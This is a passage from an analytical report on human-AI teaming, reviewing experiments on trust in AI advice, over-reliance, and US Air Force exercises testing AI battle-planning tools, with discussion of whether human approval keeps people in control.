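People with little background in AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations, according to a statistical model. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot rely on it more appropriately. People who were more confident in their own ability also switched less often. Participants who got every practice round right switched after 18 percent of recommendations, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

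The curve shows how often people switched but not whether they were right to. The most knowledgeable people switched even less than the beginners, which could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Some evidence suggests good judgement. Among people who did poorly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, about what guessing would produce, so many of them lacked the skill to check the advice.

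*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

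The cadets seemed no more willing than the public to accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. If the advice was right in about half the trials, as the random assignment suggests, both groups would have rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The rate may be this high because the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch.

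Cadets switched almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of calibrated trust. Testing is a sensible reason to trust a system outside the laboratory, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not help the cadets decide when to follow it.

### Dividing the work

Madison and colleagues propose several ways to make teams of people and machines more effective. One is to assign roles with team design patterns, which are reusable templates that break a job into steps and give each step to a person or a machine. In a flood, a program might calculate routes and check fuel, the coordinator might rank the districts, and another person might only check incoming reports for errors. The Army group envisions a library of these patterns, and team members could reassign work when they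 notice that a person or program is performing poorly.

In one cited experiment, a team scheduling its work did best when a person mediated between the AI and the other people. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combined teams outperformed the better of the person or AI alone by 0.22, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better on both tests.

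This is the most promising evidence for any of the group's proposals, but it is weak. Experiments that divide the work may differ from others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they compared. Dividing the work well also requires knowing who is better at each step, which changes as the AI improves. If the program learns to judge which patients can wait, a pattern that reserves this judgement for the coordinator may lower the team's performance, although people may have other reasons for keeping the pattern.

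### Explanations and stated confidence

The 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations on either test, although explanations should help a person notice when the AI's reasoning is faulty. For example, if the program says it is sending boats north because the northern channel is open, the coordinator can object that a tree has blocked it. In the 2026 analysis, teams with explanations had a larger advantage over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar effect on synergy.

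Explanations could produce that result just by making people follow the AI more often. In the hotel-review task, an explanation that persuaded everyone to follow the AI every time would have raised the team's accuracy from 69 to 73 percent. This would have increased the team's advantage over people working alone, even if no one got better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) provides direct evidence that supporting information can increase over-reliance. People who rated sentences with help from an AI assistant tended to rely on it too much when they saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. Showing two opposing verdicts, each with its own argument, seemed to reduce the problem. A coordinator might therefore learn more from the best cases for plan A and plan B than from one long defence of the program's choice.

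People's satisfaction with an explanation is also a poor measure of its value. In the game where people corrected an agent and then judged its updates, Solomon and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with the demonstrations. The average rating was 4.98 among people who saw the familiar board and 4.90 among those who saw the board with the greatest contrast, although the second group was much better at recognising harmful updates. At the end, participants could play a final round themselves or let the agent play for them, and their bonus depended on the score. The greatest-contrast group was the only one in which the people who chose the agent had better agents than those who didn't.

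In principle, showing people the AI's confidence in each answer could produce synergy even if the person and the AI were equally accurate overall. Suppose the coordinator is right 70 percent of the time in every kind of case. The program is right 90 percent of the time in the half of cases where it is confident and 50 percent of the time in the rest, so it is also right 70 percent of the time overall. If the coordinator follows the program when it is confident and relies on their own judgment otherwise, the team will be right 80 percent of the time.

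The experiments have not shown this benefit consistently. Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 review, and in *Human-AI Complementarity* it contributed to over-reliance. People may ignore or misread the confidence figures, which may also be wrong. Madison and colleagues note that methods for estimating uncertainty often become too slow in complex problems, or cover only the model's own uncertainty. For example, a program could report high confidence in a route because it lacked data showing that the channel was blocked.

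A program's confidence may be more useful for dividing the work than for persuading the person who makes the decision. The program could handle the cases where its confidence has proved reliable and pass the others to the coordinator without showing its own answer first. This would save the coordinator's attention, but nobody would catch the program's confident mistakes unless the coordinator also checked a random sample of the cases it handled.

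### Understanding one another

A shared mental model is a common understanding of the task, each member's role and what each member can do. It should help a coordinator predict when the program will fail, and help the program infer the purpose of an order. Madison and colleagues cite mission-planning research in which a program represented the commander's intent and checked its understanding with the user. A flood program could check its understanding by replying, "You want the hospital empty by six, even if the farms wait until tomorrow."

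This would catch some misunderstandings, but it is much harder to know whether the coordinator understands the program. The Army group says researchers still lack good ways to measure shared mental models, so it is difficult to tell whether a team performs well because it has one.

People can also believe that a system is changing when it isn't. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants reviewed the output of simulated systems whose accuracy stayed constant. They thought the system became less accurate over time when it located objects in images, and more accurate when it classified texts by topic. A coordinator's impression that the program has improved since morning is therefore weak evidence that it has, and the coordinator may need regular test results to track its accuracy.

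### Choosing and training people

Madison and colleagues suggest that empathy, emotional intelligence or an ability to combine simple skills might make someone a better partner for an AI. They cite training programmes that helped people calibrate their trust, and research in which practice improved reasoning about uncertainty in some contexts. The cognitive tests in the GUIDE study also suggested that some people make better trainers than others.

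The West Point results are encouraging but can't show whether selection or training made the difference. Cadets volunteered for a little course credit and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Since none of those factors predicted who followed wrong advice, teaching people more about AI may not be enough. An experiment that randomly assigned cadets to different training would be more informative.

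Practice with feedback may also have mixed effects. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that telling people how their decisions turned out increased their average trust in the AI, but made both over-trust and under-trust more common. More people improved on their original answers, but others made large errors that offset the benefit. One bad result can make someone reject good advice afterwards. Training for the flood coordinator should probably include many simulated floods, so that a single lucky or unlucky plan doesn't determine how much they trust the program.

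### When the person is also the trainer

A coordinator who trusts the program too much may also teach it badly. Suppose the program proposes 100 assignments, 20 of them bad. A careful coordinator catches 16 of the bad ones and approves the rest, so about 5 percent of the approvals are mistaken. A coordinator who trusts the program and checks only half the assignments catches 8, which raises the share to about 13 percent. If the program learns from these approvals, it will treat more of its own errors as good decisions.

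More data may not fix this, because the mistaken approvals follow the program's systematic errors and so won't cancel out as random errors tend to. Too little trust is also harmful, because a coordinator who replaces good assignments trains the program to avoid them.

No study appears to have tracked a trainer's trust, the quality of their feedback and the performance of the agent that learns from it together. *Human-AI Complementarity* comes closest, because its raters make the kind of judgements developers use to supervise AI systems, and over-reliance can make those judgements less accurate. Solomon and colleagues measured whether people accepted harmful updates, but not whether trust affected the corrections they gave.

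Honeycutt and colleagues studied the reverse, how giving feedback affects trust. People who corrected the boxes around objects in images trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. The researchers found no such difference when participants adjusted the list of words that a text system treated as most relevant, a task with no single correct answer. Frequent correction might therefore keep some people from trusting a system too much, but it could also make them distrust one that works well.

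In the aircraft experiments, every participant gave an answer before seeing any advice. A flood program could do the same for a few assignments each day by asking the coordinator to choose before it shows its proposal. It could then learn from a first choice that its advice had not influenced, even if the coordinator later changed their mind. This would take more of the coordinator's time than approving a proposal.

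## What have trials in operational decision-making shown?

Few of the experiments so far have involved people who plan operations for a living. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with such people in a series of exercises. It reports large gains in speed and, in one exercise, in plan quality. These results are mainly evidence about decision support, meaning software that advises people, and much weaker evidence about interactive learning.

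The difference between a decision-support tool and an interactive learner matters after a mistake. Suppose the flood coordinator rejects an assignment because it sends boats under a bridge that is now too low. Either system can offer another assignment, but the interactive learner also avoids the bridge in the next hour's assignment, without a programmer changing anything.

### Three sprints in Las Vegas

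The exercises are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each lasted about two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, where programmers built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Six companies and one team of military programmers took part in each of the last two exercises of 2025. In the third exercise, American, Canadian and British personnel used the tools. They included officers and enlisted staff with varying experience, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*.

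Each exercise covered one small part of battle management:

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tools recommended | Which actions were possible and permissible | Which available system to use | Whole courses of action |
| Reported speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute |
| Reported quality | No more mistakes than people | On a par with people | 97 percent viable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |

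According to MilitarySpot, crews in DASH 1 worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Practice may therefore account for some of the sevenfold gain. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

The speed gain in DASH 2 depends on how it is measured. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the series, said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about 8 seconds. Per plan, the software was 400 times as fast, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). It finished its full set of plans 120 times as fast. But Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the gain at 16 times, according to Collins (2026) in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*.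 He may have been measuring a longer part of the process, though the published accounts don't explain the difference.

Claude also told reporters in September 2025 that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of the software choosing infrared equipment for cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This kind of mistake is harder to catch than an absurd one, because the checker has to know the equipment and think of the weather.

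The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as people. This is compatible with Claude's remark, since people also produce plans that would fail. The same account mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time. It adds that one adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent, though that figure is an estimate.

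### What does 97 percent mean?

The best-known results come from DASH 3, held in September 2025. According to the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent for the best tool. Ohlund said the tools were up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods. He also said they needed less than a minute, but cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves nearly two, so the two claims are probably based on different measurements.

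The Air Force rated the plans itself. It has not named the raters, and no full technical report appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell what counted as viable, how many plans were rated, or whether the raters knew which plans came from software. Whether they knew could matter a good deal, because raters may assume a plan is sound if it looks tidy and complete.

The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 percent seems to describe people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results favours whichever one was lucky. If seven tools each had an 80 percent chance of producing a viable plan, and raters marked 20 plans from each, the best score would average about 91 percent. Such luck is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap, but the average tool may have been much closer to the people. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the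 best tool with the best crew, would be fairer.

Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour to solve them. Participants had about 20 pages of background to read beforehand, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of it. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them.

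DASH 3 therefore tested how well people and software apply unfamiliar written material under time pressure. This is part of planning, and software may well be better at it. The gap would probably be smaller if the staff knew the problems well or the information arrived disorganized. In the flood, district reports would come in by radio, incomplete and out of order, and nobody would have time to reformat them.

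DASH 3 also did not settle whether developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers manually announced events such as airfield closures. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a factually correct plan can still fail to account for clouds.

The published scores also compare people's plans with the software's, although the Air Force wants people and software to plan together. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, but the scores don't include the share of those plans that were viable after people had finished them. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory told Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. She may be right,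 but the DASH 3 figures don't test this, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams on average did worse than the better of the person or the machine alone. DASH 2 did compare unassisted people with people who had the tools. That comparison can show whether the tools help people (augmentation), but not whether the team outperforms both people and software working alone (synergy).

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If software performed all 13 steps and got each one right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors.

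### Programmers in the loop

Battle managers influenced the DASH tools by giving feedback to programmers, who then changed the code. Developers watched crews work without assistance, built a prototype, and revised it after tests. The DASH teams followed the same process as the protein specialists that Amershi and colleagues described, but completed each cycle much faster.

The Air Force further shortened the feedback loop between users and developers in May 2026 with MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an official account by Henley, describes airmen and members of the Space Force looking for faults in the tools' reasoning and reporting them to developers who sat directly behind them. Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the exercise, said the developers made changes rapidly and that the volume and quality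 of plans rose remarkably in the second week. The crews had also had a week's practice by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

This is a sensible way to design software, but it would be hard to keep up once the software is in use, because most headquarters won't have a development team in the room. In Madison and colleagues' terms, it does not scale in the number of people, because 50 crews would need 50 groups of programmers or have to wait their turn. A fix for one crew could also change the tool for another crew that was happy with it.

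MASH also combined steps that the earlier exercises had tested separately. In each run, one company's tool identified possible actions, another's matched them with available resources, and a third's built courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Linking tools from competing companies was a technical achievement, but it also lets an early mistake affect later steps. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right in about 73 percent of cases. A later tool might catch an earlier error or build an elaborate plan on it.

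The Air Force has not published viability figures for MASH. When Ohlund spoke to reporters for DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), analysts were still working on the data, and he described only early trends towards faster decisions. The most specific result comes from one participant, Capt. Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six with the tool.

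Another DASH followed in July 2026. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the developers and operators could this time see measurements of each run while it was under way, and the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may act). Changing the rules partway through is close to the flood coordinator's problem at two o'clock, when the hospital suddenly comes first. But the account gives no results and doesn't explain how the new rules reached the software. The exercise tested learning only if the tools had to work out the new rules from what people accepted and rejected, which would be much harder than following rules that someone typed in.

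COA-GPT, which redrafted its plans after typed comments, is closer to interactive learning than any of these tools appear to be, but its designers did not test it with working staff. There is still little evidence about how systems learn from realistic users, because most studies of learning have not included them and the trials with such users have shown little about learning.

Scale AI's work for military headquarters has the same gap and less evidence. Scale AI claims in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an e-book, that its AI agents cut planning time by 36 percent. Scale AI says the e-book includes results from Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The page gives no baseline, number of plans or measure of quality to support the figure.

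This figure is at least plausible compared with the much larger DASH figures. If drafting took up 40 percent of planning time and software cut drafting time by 90 percent, planning would take 36 percent less time overall. A headquarters would still have to hold meetings, consult allies and get approvals. But the same reduction could also come from less checking, which would not be a good reason to buy the software.

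### Practising against simulated commanders

An interactive learner needs many episodes to learn from, which wargames might supply. In late 2025, the Air Force asked companies for systems in which AI agents could represent every participant in a wargame and play against people, alongside them or against one another. On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, director of the Air Force's Studies and Analysis office, said it would use AI for both its own side and the adversary's. He suggested building "personas of commanders and operators" to bring in the confusion of war, which he said planners don't really know how to model (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

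These are plans, and nobody has published results. If the simulated commanders were good enough, they could be used beyond wargames to train a planning agent on thousands of simulated operations before a real one. The robot experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues are a reason for caution, because methods that worked with simulated supervisors could fail with real ones. Developers would need to compare a commander persona with how real commanders behave, ideally including when they are tired. Niewood also noted that adversaries may think differently from Americans.

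### Which problems did the trials test?

In 2019, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, where AI could help with command and control. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, answered with a framework for judging whether a given AI system suits a given problem. It describes each problem by ten characteristics:

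- how often people must plan and replan, and how fast the environment changes
- how complex the problem is, and how far one can reduce it to simpler ones
- how much data there is, how cluttered the environment is, and how much information is missing
- how clear the goals are, how random the results of actions are, and what the risks and benefits are

The framework then compares these with the AI system's capabilities. A panel of experts rated how well different capabilities suit different problems, and the researchers worked through three cases, including one about recovering stranded personnel.

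The first characteristic, operational tempo, is the rate at which people must plan, replan and act. The second, the rate of environment change, is how quickly earlier tactics and learning go out of date. The flood coordinator plans every hour, but what the program has learned about travel times may hold until the water rises, perhaps 12 hours later. A program that gets one score an hour would then have 12 scores to learn from before it had to start again. If the water rose every three hours, it would have only three scores. A tool that only gives advice from current data doesn't face this limit, which is one reason a good result for decision support may not carry over to learning.

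By these standards, the 2025 exercises were most demanding in their tempo and complexity. Unclear goals were less of a challenge, because participants in DASH 3 received a written statement of what the commander wanted. Ohlund says that later exercises will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be closer to the decisions that Madison and colleagues have in mind, but raters would find it harder to agree on what counts as viable.

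### Civil control rooms and an oil-and-water problem

Civil operators make some of the same kinds of decision. AI4REALNET, a European project, works on AI for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. These are promising places to study interactive learning because the work goes on every day. A railway dispatcher who overrules a program's plan for a delayed train can usually see within hours whether the trains got back on schedule, and similar delays soon recur. But a method that depends on daily repetition might fail in a rare emergency, when operators most need help.

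For disaster response, *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) has a better design than the published DASH comparisons. It compares four ways to manage a spill:

| Set-up | What people do |
|---|---|
| People only | Three experts use shared spreadsheets, static maps and a text chat |
| AI only | The incident commander sets the goal, then five AI agents work alone |
| Approval | The agents write one complete plan, and the commander accepts or rejects it |
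| Full collaboration | Three experts and five agents share information and divide the work as it changes |

A study like this can test for synergy because it includes both people working alone and AI working alone. In the approval set-up, the agents start over after a rejection, and their only feedback is that one plan was wrong.

However, the last two set-ups differ in several ways. Full collaboration adds a shared workspace, changing roles and a method for calibrating trust, and it uses three experts, while the approval set-up uses one. If full collaboration did better, the extra expertise might be the reason. Testing whether the agents had learned from the experts would also require a second spill, to see whether corrections from the first carried over.

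### Can people check plans as fast as software writes them?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up the dispute over speed in Washington in September 2026, at a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian effects of military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the witnesses mainly argued that a person's approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make.

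According to the Air Force, two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds per solution, a person would need 50 hours to check one tool's output. In practice, a crew would look at the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so the software would eliminate most of the options before the crew saw them. If nearly all of those few were sound, automation bias would make the occasional bad one easy to miss.

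But faster drafting can leave more time for checking. If a crew has 20 minutes and software cuts drafting from 19 minutes to one, the crew has 19 minutes to look for mistakes instead of one, and the decision should be better. The critics' case is strongest if the deadline shrinks along with the drafting time, or if people spend the time they save on something else. Sochia's crew at MASH provides a small piece of evidence for the second possibility. Instead of checking one task more carefully, the crew completed five or six in the same period, or roughly one every ten minutes.

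The armed services reply that people will keep the final decision. Claude expects to need a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure plans are viable. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted DASH, said the human would always be the final decision-maker. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons also requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

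This settles who decides, but the critics ask whether that person has the time and knowledge to decide well. Ohlund distinguishes a human in the loop, who helps to shape the options, from a human on the loop, who makes the final decisions after the computer has recommended, prioritised and sequenced the options. Finney's promise holds in both cases, but someone on the loop is much less likely to notice that a good option was left off the list.

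In 2025, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who managed the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, gave a more persuasive answer: keep each use of AI narrow enough that operators know roughly what the result should look like and can second-guess it. A battle manager who knows roughly which aircraft could do a job will notice a strange recommendation. Such checks become harder as the Air Force joins narrow tools into longer chains, as it did at MASH, because the operator sees the final output and may have no intuition about the steps before it.

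Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democrats in Congress wrote to defence officials in September 2026, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty operations may have resulted. The lawmakers asked for answers, and their letter is not itself evidence of a particular failure.

US Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, decides task by task how closely to supervise its AI agents. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, describes staff watching the agents do routine work while a board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do alone. For now, every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, spoke of watching the agents "learn and grow", but did not explain whether they learn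 from the staff's corrections or engineers retrain them.

Granting a system independence one task at a time fits the evidence that it can be reliable at one job and poor at another. The daily check is harder to judge. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what had taken a support officer six months. At that rate, each check would have to cover about three months of an officer's work.
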